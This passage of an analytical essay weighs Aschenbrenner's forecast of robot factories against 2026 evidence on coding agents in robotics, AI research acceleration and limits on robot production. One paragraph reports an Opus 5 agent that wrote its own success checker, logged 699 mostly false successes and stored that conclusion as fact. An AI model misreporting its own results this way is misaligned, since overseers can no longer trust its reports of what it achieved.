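| Overall | 70.2% | 41.4% | 88.0% |

Partial successes count as half, and the stacking score is the average tower height as a share of ten blocks. Live control worked best but was slow: a typical attempt took 12.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 for a finished program. The samples are small because each program was tested on only ten scenes per task, and live control on only five.

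### How much human work the agents replaced

In these tests the agents took over programming, debugging, practice and most of the tidying up between attempts. People still built the robot, supplied the software tools, chose the tasks, set up the test scenes and confirmed the results. Measuring the hours saved would require human engineers to do the same tasks with the same equipment.

The agents saved human effort partly by using more robot time. On the motor line, Kim and colleagues recorded all their original demonstrations in 19 minutes, although they also had to design the rest of the system. An agent in the *SEAR* tests could spend 12 hours practising with a banana and a bowl. That makes sense when robots are idle and engineers are scarce, but less so if robots are the scarce resource.

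Coding agents may save more work when a robot moves to a new site. *WetRobo* (2026) tested a coding agent on three basic tasks in biology laboratories. For a task involving a cap, the researchers also trained a vision-language-action model on demonstrations from one laboratory. That model worked there but failed in a second, while the coding agent succeeded in both. People still recorded demonstrations by teleoperation for the agent to use.

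### Where the agents got stuck

The failures help show whether more and cleverer agents would solve robotics. Wang and colleagues examined all 116 failed or partly failed tests on the real two-armed robot and found no scene that was physically impossible. In 87 of the tests, the program had stopped at a limit or followed a rule that the agent had chosen, typically after a single mishap during practice. Fable 5.1, for instance, set the arm's maximum reach at 0.49 metres, but a better researcher would have checked and found that tilting the gripper by 15 degrees extended it to 0.56 metres. For simple tasks like these, the evidence supports Aschenbrenner's view that the hardware is good enough and the software is the obstacle.

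The agents also judged their own success poorly. One Opus 5 agent, practising in simulation without an outside judge, wrote a program to detect whether it had placed an object correctly. The program reported success 699 times and was wrong in 91% of those cases. The agent saved its faulty conclusion as a fact, and every later session started with it. That run scored 4.6%, while two otherwise identical runs scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

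Models can also benefit from knowledge shared by other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% on the hardest simulated tasks without a library, 42.4% with its own library and 60.6% with one written by Opus 5. Millions of automated researchers could copy each other's discoveries this way much faster than human laboratories do, but they could copy errors just as easily, so they would need reliable physical tests to catch them.

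The shortage of robot data also affected the agents. In another version of the experiment, an Opus 5 agent trained a vision-language-action model on successful runs of its own programs. Among the hardest tasks, the trained model succeeded 20.8% of the time on those with fewer than 50 demonstrations and 94% on those with at least 300. Some of that difference is probably due to difficulty, because harder tasks produce fewer successes to learn from. But the simulator for the hardest tasks was also slow, producing about a seventh as many demonstrations per hour as a simpler one. More computers would ease that limit, as long as the simulation is accurate enough to be useful.

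Fable 5.1 learned to type on a number pad at more than five keys a second after only two and a half hours on a real robot hand with 22 joints. Wang and colleagues later found it hard to build an accurate simulation of the same hand. The typing result is encouraging for robot hands, which Brooks considers the weakest part of the hardware, but the difficulty of simulating the hand suggests that agents can't yet do all their practice in simulation.

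### Whether robots are following language models

Optimists about robotics often argue that robot models will improve the way language models did. Vedder, who also co-wrote the π0.7 paper, divides the history of language models into three stages. From 2019 to 2023, developers trained ever larger models to predict text from the web. In 2023 and 2024, they put more effort into choosing and commissioning better text. Since then, they have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, using problems from fields such as mathematics and coding.

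Vedder places robot learning between the first and second stages. He argues that imitation made chatbots tend to guess confidently and then treat their own wrong answers as evidence, and that reinforcement learning fixed most of this. He expects it to make robots more reliable in the same way.

Some evidence already fits this view. Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning for the model it released in November 2025, and according to The Robot Report's *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models* (2025), the company said the model could double a robot's throughput. Physical Intelligence later trained π0.7 on recordings of such specialised models at work. When it left out all the recordings of its robots working autonomously, π0.7 was slower and less reliable. These gains came from practice on real robots, but Vedder expects the decisive gains to come from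 simulation.

Other writers also compare robots to past language models, but place them at different stages. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* likens them to OpenAI's 2019 model, GPT-2, because they still struggle with simple tasks such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, argues that robotics had its "GPT-3 moment" in July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. The table shows what each view would imply if robots now improved as fast as language models did.

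| View | Stage that robots have reached | What would follow at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| The Information | GPT-2 (2019), reached in 2026 | A robot equivalent of ChatGPT around 2030 |
| Lee | GPT-3 (2020), reached in 2023 | An equivalent of ChatGPT in 2025 and of the coding agent Claude Code in 2028 |
| Vedder | Between web text and chosen data (about 2023), reached in 2026 | Reinforcement learning starts to make robots dependable around 2027 |

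Lee's version has already missed its first date, though he says only that robotics is on a similar path, not that it will move at the same speed. The views differ partly because Lee is describing a method, since RT-2 was the first large language model trained to produce robot movements directly, while The Information is describing how well robots work. π0.7 can slice a courgette, but a GPT-2 comparison could still be fair if most robots fail at most kitchen jobs.

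The assumption that robotics will advance at the same pace is also doubtful, because robot data is scarce. But robotics researchers already know which methods worked for language, and they have far more money and computing power than OpenAI had in 2019.

Abhinav Gupta, a co-founder of Skild AI, told Tutova (2026), in *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*, that this moment is real but will come one deployment at a time. Robots would not spread suddenly as ChatGPT did, because each new workplace takes some effort. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, is more hopeful about reducing that effort. He points out that an instruction such as "put away the groceries" doesn't specify where everything goes, while a single demonstration shows a robot exactly what to do. If robots could reliably learn a job from one demonstration, without further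 training, most of the set-up work that engineers did on the motor line would disappear.

### Slower progress than in mathematics and software

AI has advanced much faster in mathematics and software than in robotics. In 2023, GPT-4 was at the level of a smart high-school student, by Aschenbrenner's comparison, and the robot model RT-2 could pick up a banana and move it to the number 3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that by September 2026 the model of that name had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems, and had helped to solve long-standing open problems. At OpenAI's research organisation, AI agents now put in far more working days than people do. The best robot models have reached 80% at folding shirts with unfamiliar robot arms.

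GPT-6 Astra can solve almost all the problems on one of the hardest mathematics tests, but the programs it wrote for a two-armed robot got a banana into a bowl only half the time. One reason for the gap is that a computer can check a proof or test a program in seconds and do so millions of times, whereas a robot has to try each movement, and a person or another system has to judge correctly whether it worked.

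Aschenbrenner's claim about robotics is conditional on automated researchers that nobody has yet built, so it is consistent with this gap and with slow progress by human engineers. The gap does count against the simpler idea that a model clever enough for research mathematics will automatically be able to handle objects. It also affects the timing, because the less people have achieved in robotics by the time automated researchers arrive, the more physical trials those researchers will have to run.

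A more direct test of his mechanism is whether stronger language models make better robotics engineers, and so far they do. In the *SEAR* tests without a library, the five models' scores on the hardest simulated tasks rose with their general ability. Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by only one point on a general index of AI ability, 48 to 47, but it solved 61.9% of the tasks, compared with 46.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models are also getting better at controlling robots themselves. On Anthropic's Embody benchmark, which combines tests on several kinds of robot, scores rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. Neither model could control a humanoid without a previously trained policy.

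## When the essay expects robots and factories

*Situational Awareness* implies a date of roughly 2029 to 2033 for robot factories. Aschenbrenner gives no year for them, but he dates the steps that lead up to them and adds that robots might cause "a few years of delay". By December 2026, AI research had sped up about as much as he had expected by then, and he was still telling his investors to expect superintelligence in 2028.

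### The dates in the essay

Most of the relevant dates are in the chapter on the intelligence explosion.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| AI matches or beats the best human AI researchers | By the end of 2027 |
| Superintelligence, main forecast | 2028 |
| Superintelligence, slower path | 2028/29, or by the end of the decade |
| Superintelligence begins to dominate economic growth | 2030, with a question mark |
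| Robots work well | After "a few years of delay" at most |
| A century's worth of technology arrives in less than ten years | The 2030s |
| Robots run factories without people | "Soon" after AI starts to direct them |
| Robot factories build more robot factories | No date |

Aschenbrenner describes the slower path twice, and the two versions differ slightly. In a summary of possible obstacles, research reaches ten times its old pace by 2028 and superintelligence follows by the end of the decade. In a later, more detailed schedule, both happen in 2028/29. He doesn't explain whether labels like 2028/29 mean any time in those two years or only the months around New Year.

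The year 2030 comes from a table of growth eras that Aschenbrenner adapted from the economist Robin Hanson. It lists when each era, from hunting to industry, "began to dominate" the world economy, and how long the economy then took to double. The last row has "Superintelligence?", the year 2030 and four question marks for the doubling time. Taken literally, this means that the new kind of growth already outweighs the old by 2030, so robot factories would have to spread before then. That fits only his fastest dates. The question marks suggest that he meant 2030 as a round number for the start of the new era.

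Aschenbrenner expects the 2030s to resemble the whole 20th century compressed into less than ten years, from the first aeroplanes to the Moon landing and beyond. He imagines a workforce that includes "robot technicians" moving at ten times human speed or more. These robots would have to be at work near the start of the decade to contribute their share of that progress. Fitting a century of research into ten years requires ten times the old pace. If physical experiments had to wait for robots until 2035, they would need to run at 20 times the old pace to catch up by 2040.

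### Working out the window

The essay's implied date is a simple sum:

first robot-built factories = arrival of superintelligence + delay caused by robots

If "a few years" means one to three, superintelligence in 2028 would put the robots and factories between 2029 and 2031. Superintelligence in 2030, the latest date on the slower path, would put them between 2031 and 2033.

The lower end of that reading is generous, since few people would call one year "a few". A five-year delay would move the window to 2033 to 2035. But Aschenbrenner presents the delay only as plausible and says he doesn't expect it to be longer. Much of the delay would disappear if human engineers got robots working before AGI arrived.

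The start of the delay is also unclear. Aschenbrenner assigns the robotics problem to "AGIs/superintelligences", so work could start as soon as automated researchers exist, even before superintelligence.

| The delay starts with | Arrival | Factories one to three years later |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | End of 2027 | End of 2028 to end of 2030 |
| Superintelligence, main forecast | 2028 | 2029 to 2031 |
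| Superintelligence, detailed slower path | 2028/29 | 2029 to 2032 |
| Superintelligence, latest date | 2030 | 2031 to 2033 |

The end of the delay is just as uncertain. Aschenbrenner is answering people who think that poor robots will hold back AI's effects on the physical world, which suggests that the delay ends once robots work. But he names three causes, and the last one goes further:

1. Researchers have to solve the remaining machine-learning problems.
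2. They have to test robots in the physical world, which takes longer than testing them in simulation.
3. Manufacturers have to increase production of the first robots, before robots can build factories themselves.

Aschenbrenner counts the early production of robots as part of the delay, so the more natural reading is that the delay ends when robots can build factories. If it ends when robots first work, the time needed to manufacture them in large numbers must be added, and every date in the table becomes later.

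Aschenbrenner doesn't estimate how long any of the three steps would take, and he offers no calculation for "a few years". The steps overlap, because companies already train, test and manufacture robots at the same time, so three steps of a year each would take less than three years in total. Automated researchers could shorten the first two but would have less influence over the third, which depends on factories, suppliers and orders for parts. His estimate is therefore a guess about manufacturing as much as about AI.

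The window also leaves out public resistance. Aschenbrenner expects society to obstruct the rapid expansion of robot factories, and he thinks regulation could keep people in some jobs that AI does better. He suggests that military competition might force governments to remove such barriers for weapons production. So the first large robot factories could be military, and civilian ones could come after 2033 even if the technology is ready.

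### How the schedule stood in December 2026

The detailed slower path is the easiest part of the forecast to check, because Aschenbrenner attached a speed to each stage.

| Period | What Aschenbrenner expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | AI nearly replaces engineers but has blind spots, and work goes 1.5 to 2 times as fast | Probably reached at Anthropic |
| 2027/28 | AI can do more than 90% of the research, and progress is over 3 times as fast | Not reached |
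| 2028/29 | Progress is at least 10 times as fast and leads to superintelligence | Not reached |

The best evidence for the first row is METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR measured progress with an index that combines results from many benchmarks. It compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

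The answer depends a good deal on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores might understate its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

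Outsiders can't fully check the work, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and took no payment for the assessment, but readers have to trust its judgement on the redacted evidence.

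Even so, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Multiplying the two estimates gives AI's own contribution:

1 + (1.9 − 1) × 0.8 ≈ 1.7

So AI alone would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.7, in the middle of Aschenbrenner's range for 2026/27. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes the same figure from METR's report. Both inputs are uncertain, and METR said a total speed-up of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

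Anthropic may be ahead of the essay's schedule. For 2026/27, Aschenbrenner expected AI to speed up *work* by 1.5 to 2 times, with progress only beginning to accelerate, whereas METR measured progress itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, partly because the supply of chips is limited.

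The figures in Aschenbrenner's November letter illustrate how wide that gap can be. 晓静 reports that Anthropic's engineers each delivered more than 45 times as much code as in 2024, and that AI agents worked 19 hours for every hour worked by a human researcher. Yet Aschenbrenner concedes that researchers who write 50 times as much code may run only about twice as many experiments. Experiments still need scarce GPUs, and some decisions still need people. Anyone who judged the schedule by the volume of code would think the last row of the table had already come true.

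Anthropic's own threshold for this kind of acceleration is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

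All of this evidence comes from one company, while Aschenbrenner's schedule describes the whole field. OpenAI's figures on agents' working days suggest something similar is happening there, but they measure effort rather than progress.

Aschenbrenner's broader record is good. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes the journalist Stephen Witt, who lists several of the essay's predictions for 2027 and writes that all of them have come true. They include AI that outperforms people with doctorates at intellectual tasks and spending on AI infrastructure that rivals the US defence budget. A stricter review on the Effective Altruism Forum, *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, used evidence up to the middle of 2026. It graded three major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. None of the successes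 Witt lists depended on robots, so they support the essay's dates for AGI more than the delay it expects between AGI and robots.

### What forecasters expect next

The next row of the schedule requires AI that can do more than 90% of an AI researcher's job. The AI Futures Project now expects more than that in 2027. The group includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. It calls AI a "superhuman AI researcher" once a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

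Kokotajlo's forecasts moved a long way during 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), his median date for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. This milestone, which is easier to reach than a superhuman AI researcher, is the point at which a company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By August he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and he expected faster progress than anyone else in the group. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their views that month as only slightly changed. Then METR published its report, and in the new update on 10 November every author put the superhuman AI researcher's likely arrival in 2027.

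They reached that date by several routes, and the table shows four of them.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
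| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because these methods draw heavily on the same company's recent experience. If the past year at Anthropic was unusual, most of the dates are too early. The February date deserves the least weight. Before METR's report, a speed-up of this size by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of the full model. Lifland and colleagues kept only the cases that matched that speed-up, so the result depends on a small set of futures that were unlikely under the model. They say that the model was wrong and that they don't yet know why.

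The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks, enough to automate all white-collar work. That would be about a year ahead of the slower path the essay describes in detail. Starting from around the beginning of 2028, Aschenbrenner's rule of adding one to three years for robots gives 2029 to 2031. The group's forecast doesn't cover that step, because white-collar work doesn't include assembling a robot.

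These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align such systems with human intentions. A pause would push back the research dates, but human engineers could keep improving robots during it. Robots might then be less of an obstacle when automated researchers arrived, which would shorten the delay after superintelligence.

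### Aschenbrenner's letter of November 2026

Aschenbrenner gives his most recent dates in a 167-page letter to investors, which Dina reports became public after a stock analyst posted it online. He predicts that AI will progress as much in 2027 as it would in two to six years at the 2024 pace, with a median of about three years. He expects AI to have fully automated about 95% of Anthropic's model-development tasks by November 2027. By the end of that year, superhuman research systems could have replaced most human AI researchers, and superintelligence would follow in 2028.

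Three years of progress in one sounds extreme, but METR's central estimate is that Anthropic has just had almost two. The forecast therefore requires the acceleration to continue, though not to change in kind. Suppose that progress starts 2027 at 1.75 times the old pace, the middle of Aschenbrenner's current estimate, and rises steadily through the year. To average three, it has to reach 4.25 by December:

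(1.75 + 4.25) ÷ 2 = 3

That is an increase of about 2.4 times. If the pace grew by the same factor again in 2028, it would end that year at around ten times the old rate, the figure the essay gives for 2028/29. Aschenbrenner is in effect repeating his slower schedule from 2024, except that he now prefers 2028 to 2029 for the last step. His low estimate of two years is close to what would happen if Anthropic's pace stayed where it is.

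Aschenbrenner also dates the start of the physical buildout, which he did not do in the essay. According to 晓静, he expects the letter's second phase to begin in 2028, when robots would start to build and maintain data centres and AI would also help build semiconductor plants. A caption in the same article puts this after 2028, so the start may be a little later. The first useful construction robots would then arrive at about the same time as superintelligence, with almost none of the delay that the essay allows for.

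Robots could be building data centres before any robots build robot factories. Ordinary factories with human workers could make the construction robots, and human crews could work beside them. So the prediction could come true in 2028 while growth in robot production still depended entirely on people. It is consistent with a window that opens around 2029, but it includes no date for the factories themselves.

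It is still a demanding prediction. A building site changes every day, and general-purpose robot models still often fail at tasks they weren't trained on. Robots would probably start with repetitive jobs, such as moving equipment and replacing parts inside data centres, where every aisle looks much the same.

Aschenbrenner's investments suggest that he expects physical shortages to last for some time. His fund forecasts that by 2029 computing power could sell for $26 per kilowatt-hour of electricity the chips use, about 16 times the $1.66 the market expects. If robots had built many more data centres by then, prices would fall unless demand grew even faster. He also thinks the chipmaker TSMC could earn enormous profits for several more years, before AI weakens its position by helping with chip production and plant construction. These views fit a buildout that starts slowly in 2028 and transforms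 supply only in the 2030s.

The letter is weak evidence on its own, because Aschenbrenner gains if investors believe it. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Is Now Building Itself* that he "is not a neutral observer". Anthropic is his fund's largest private holding. The fund first invested in early 2025, when the company was worth about $60 billion, and that investment had grown nearly 15-fold by the time of the listing. Varun points out that Aschenbrenner's wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive.

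These interests bear most directly on the forecasts for AI research and revenue. Aschenbrenner predicts that Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading laboratories will together earn more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, while investors expect $120 billion to $200 billion for Anthropic. His incentives on robots are mixed, because he has added them to his bets, but robots that quickly built more data centres could reduce the scarcity that makes his holdings in memory chips and computing power valuable. He was predicting superintelligence in 2028 before he had a fund to promote, and that consistency counts for more than the letter.

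### Altman's self-replicating data centres

Others in the industry also want data centres to be among the first things robots build. In October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that the company would direct its robotics programme at data centres. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that Altman described self-replicating data centres as "within grasp".

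The phrase "within grasp" gives no date, and "self-replicating" can mean very different things. In a modest version, AI running in one data centre plans the next, and robots put up the building and install equipment that people made elsewhere. In the full version, machines would also make the chips, cables, cooling systems, power equipment and the robots themselves. Only the full version resembles the industrial explosion. The modest version could speed up construction a great deal, but it would soon be limited by how much its suppliers could produce.

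Altman's plan matters more as a decision than as a forecast. If OpenAI puts its robots to work on its own building sites, it will collect construction data that general-purpose models lack, and it can redesign its buildings to suit the robots. It also has a strong reason to persist through early failures, because a shortage of computing power limits its main business. Like Aschenbrenner, though, Altman needs investors to believe in rapid growth.

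### Erdil's later dates

Ege Erdil expects all of this much later. Erdil worked at the research group Epoch AI before co-founding Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. In April 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that AI able to replace remote workers would probably arrive around 2045. Applying Aschenbrenner's rule to that date, with one to three years for robots, gives about 2046 to 2048 for the first robot-built factories.

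Erdil also expects AI to bring explosive economic growth eventually, but he disagrees with Aschenbrenner about how it starts. Aschenbrenner thinks AI research can race ahead of the rest of the economy, reach superintelligence and only then transform industry. Erdil argues that better AI requires computing power for experiments and experience from using AI in many kinds of work, as well as clever researchers. He therefore expects research, robotics and industry to advance together over decades, with no sudden arrival of superintelligence from which to measure a delay before industry changes.

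The evidence from 2026 counts against Erdil's date. If METR is even roughly right, AI is already speeding up research substantially at one company, long before the rest of the economy has changed much. But Erdil's reasoning holds up better. Aschenbrenner himself admits that 50 times as much code might bring only twice as many experiments, which is an example of the limit Erdil had in mind.

The coming year should help decide between them. Aschenbrenner's median requires the pace of progress to more than double during 2027, when AI will write even more of the code but chips will still be scarce. If Anthropic's pace instead stays near twice its old rate, experiments will look like the real constraint, and the dates for superintelligence and robot factories will both have to move later.

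## From working robots to mass production

Even if robots could do every factory job, people would have to manufacture the first large batch. Aschenbrenner includes this work in his "few years of delay". Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If output doubled every year, it would reach 100 million a year, slightly more than world car output, in about 2038. Robots could begin to build factories long before then, so "a few years" could be right for the first robot-built factories but far too short for a robot industry of that size.

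### Factories run by AI with human workers

Aschenbrenner spends only half a sentence of *Situational Awareness* on the stage in which AI directs factories and people still do the physical work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, covers it in more detail. It describes three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and finally nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost any structure. The two accounts agree on how robots replace human workers, though Aschenbrenner cited Davidson's earlier work.

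AI could observe people through the cameras and microphones of phones they wear, and guide them as they work. It could also use the recordings to improve whole factories, and coordinate projects too complicated for human managers. Forethought estimates that together these changes would raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times |
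| Better-run organisations | About 3 times |
| More people in manual jobs | About 2 times |
| All three together | About 10 times |

The estimate for workers comes from studies in which the best people at a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The extra manual workers would be people whose office jobs AI had taken over.

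Tenfold is probably too high. Physical tasks already take up 46% of working time in the United States (최, 2026, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*), so doubling manual work there would require almost everyone to do it full time. The best firms also owe some of their lead to better equipment, which advice can't replace. A plant that already runs its machines day and night would gain little from better-directed staff until it bought more machines.

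Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion because physical work is harder to automate than AI research. Physical work is more varied, there is less data on how people do it, and every attempt involves real objects. Industrial growth would also be slower at first, partly because its technology improves more slowly than AI. Forethought guesses that robots take one to four years to become twice as efficient, while AI algorithms take a year or less. AI chips take about two years to double in computing power per dollar, which is within the range for robots, so this argument depends mostly on the algorithms.

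A more important difference is that a laboratory can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as training finishes, while a company with a perfect humanoid design would need years to make millions of robots. Building a complex factory also takes longer than training a model.

### Current output and announced capacity

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, is the most detailed study of the question. It starts with current output, examines past surges in the production of other goods, and then identifies which factories and parts would limit robot production.

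| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid production has grown fastest, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. If this growth continued, manufacturers would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but Denain and Rivière consider that projection very speculative. They trust the trend for four-legged robots more, because customers already use those for inspection and security.

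Some manufacturers have announced much larger plans. On 21 October 2026 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla had begun early production on a line in Fremont, California, designed to make a million Optimus humanoids a year. In *Physical AI*, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya (2026) calculates that at full speed the line would take under three days to build as many robots as all the full-size humanoids sold in 2025.

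A production line's design capacity is a poor guide to its early output. The robot maker Agility aims to produce 10,000 humanoids a year at its RoboFab plant, but Denain and Rivière put its actual output at 150 to 500, or 1.5% to 5% of the target. At the same share of capacity, Tesla's line would make 15,000 to 50,000 robots a year, about one to three times the world's output in 2025.

Humanoids may also be the wrong robots to count. Travis Kalanick's company Atoms, which raised $1.7 billion in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz, is betting on specialised industrial machines. Palihapitiya reports that Kalanick sees humanoids as suited to small-scale tasks in places built for people. Industry already makes about 35 times as many robot arms as humanoids, and the robot that inserted cables on the South Korean motor line used ordinary arms. If better software let such arms do most factory work,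 mass production would start from a much larger base.

### How factories and parts limit production

Denain and Rivière then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became so useful that demand was almost unlimited. They assumed that human engineers and managers would run the expansion, and left out robots that build robots. Their results are therefore a baseline for Aschenbrenner's forecast, in which AI would help with the expansion.

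The first delay would be building new factories. In China, a company with unlimited money could probably open one in 6 to 9 months, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. Tesla's Shanghai plant took 8 months from groundbreaking to trial production. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more, but a US company can convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months.

Manufacturers would need about 110 million square feet of factory space to make 10 million humanoids a year, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that building the plants would take 40,000 workers and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. The floor-space estimate assumes that factories reach 60% of RoboFab's target output per square foot, which is 12 to 40 times its actual output. Car plants make vehicles at about the assumed rate, so the assumption is reasonable for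 a mature factory but optimistic for a new one.

The tightest limit on parts comes from high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Two kinds are especially scarce, planetary reducers for joints that carry a lot of weight and cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows:

3 million planetary reducers a year ÷ 6 per robot = 500,000 humanoids a year

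2 million cycloidal reducers a year ÷ 4 per robot = 500,000 humanoids a year

Both calculations assume that humanoids get the world's entire supply, so the practical limit is lower. If Optimus needs as many of these parts as the robot in the study, Tesla's line at full capacity would use twice what the world now makes. Dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (motorised moving parts) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think demand for reducers could triple or more if other companies copied this design. Simple grippers would avoid much of this problem, but they would be less dexterous.

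Other parts would run short later. Current supplies of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and position, would support 1.25 million humanoids a year, and current supplies of servo motors would support about 4.5 million. Cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful.

Suppliers can make more reducers fairly easily, because the parts need micrometre precision but not the clean rooms that chip factories use. Current expansion plans suggest that output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. With very strong demand, it could grow 10- to 30-fold. Denain and Rivière combined the limits on parts and factories to estimate how many humanoids the world could make if demand took off at the end of 2027.

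| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Assessment |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if suppliers expand quickly and factories open on time |
| More than 15 million | Possible only if things go unusually well |

The range is wide, but even its upper end is far below 100 million. Building factories would take up much of 2028, leaving only about two years of production at full speed.

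### When robots cost less than people

This expansion requires buyers, and robots are still too expensive for most jobs. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) found that robots can perform about three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings. But they are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

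The past rate is about 3% a year, according to 최, and the 40-year figure depends heavily on it. Compounded over 40 years, it makes robots about 70% cheaper:

1 − 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.70

If robot prices instead halved every one to four years, in line with Forethought's guess about robots' efficiency, the same fall would take only about two to seven years. Mass production would itself lower prices. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the writer Benjamin Todd borrows a rule from solar power that each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%. At that rate, five or six doublings would make robots 70% cheaper. Getting started would be difficult, because a 20% price cut would raise the cost-competitive share only to 0.8%, according to 최.

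The price of the robot is only part of the problem. By Todd's method, a $100,000 humanoid that worked day and night for three years would cost about $4 an hour, or $8 with maintenance. Even though running the AI would cost extra, that is less than the $13 to $26 an hour that US labourers earn. But today's robots can't do a labourer's whole job around the clock. In 최's example, a robot can make a weld, but automating the tasks around it, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

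Better software could therefore create demand even if prices stayed the same, because a robot that welds, moves the parts and inspects the result is worth much more than one that only welds. Anthropic's forecast extrapolates from past price trends, so it is little help in predicting what happens if automated researchers solve robotics. It does show that the boom in demand has not begun, and that rising sales of today's humanoids are weak evidence that it will begin soon.

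A working machine can still take years to spread. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* says that Waymo basically has working self-driving cars, but that it will be years before most taxis are driverless, because the company has to expand production and get approval from regulators. Factory robots may face fewer regulators than taxis, since they work on private sites away from the public.

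### How many doublings it takes

The time needed to expand production depends on the number of doublings and how long each one takes. From 16,000 humanoids a year to 100 million is a 6,250-fold increase:

log₂(100,000,000 ÷ 16,000) ≈ 12.6 doublings

The table gives the time from 2025 for three doubling times. Three years is the average across all the types of robot that Denain and Rivière studied. One year is slightly longer than the doubling time for four-legged robots, and six months is the recent doubling time for humanoids.

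| Humanoids a year | Doublings | Doubling every 3 years | Every year | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6.0 | 18 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| 10 million | 9.3 | 28 years | 9.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 100 million | 12.6 | 38 years | 12.6 years | 6.3 years |

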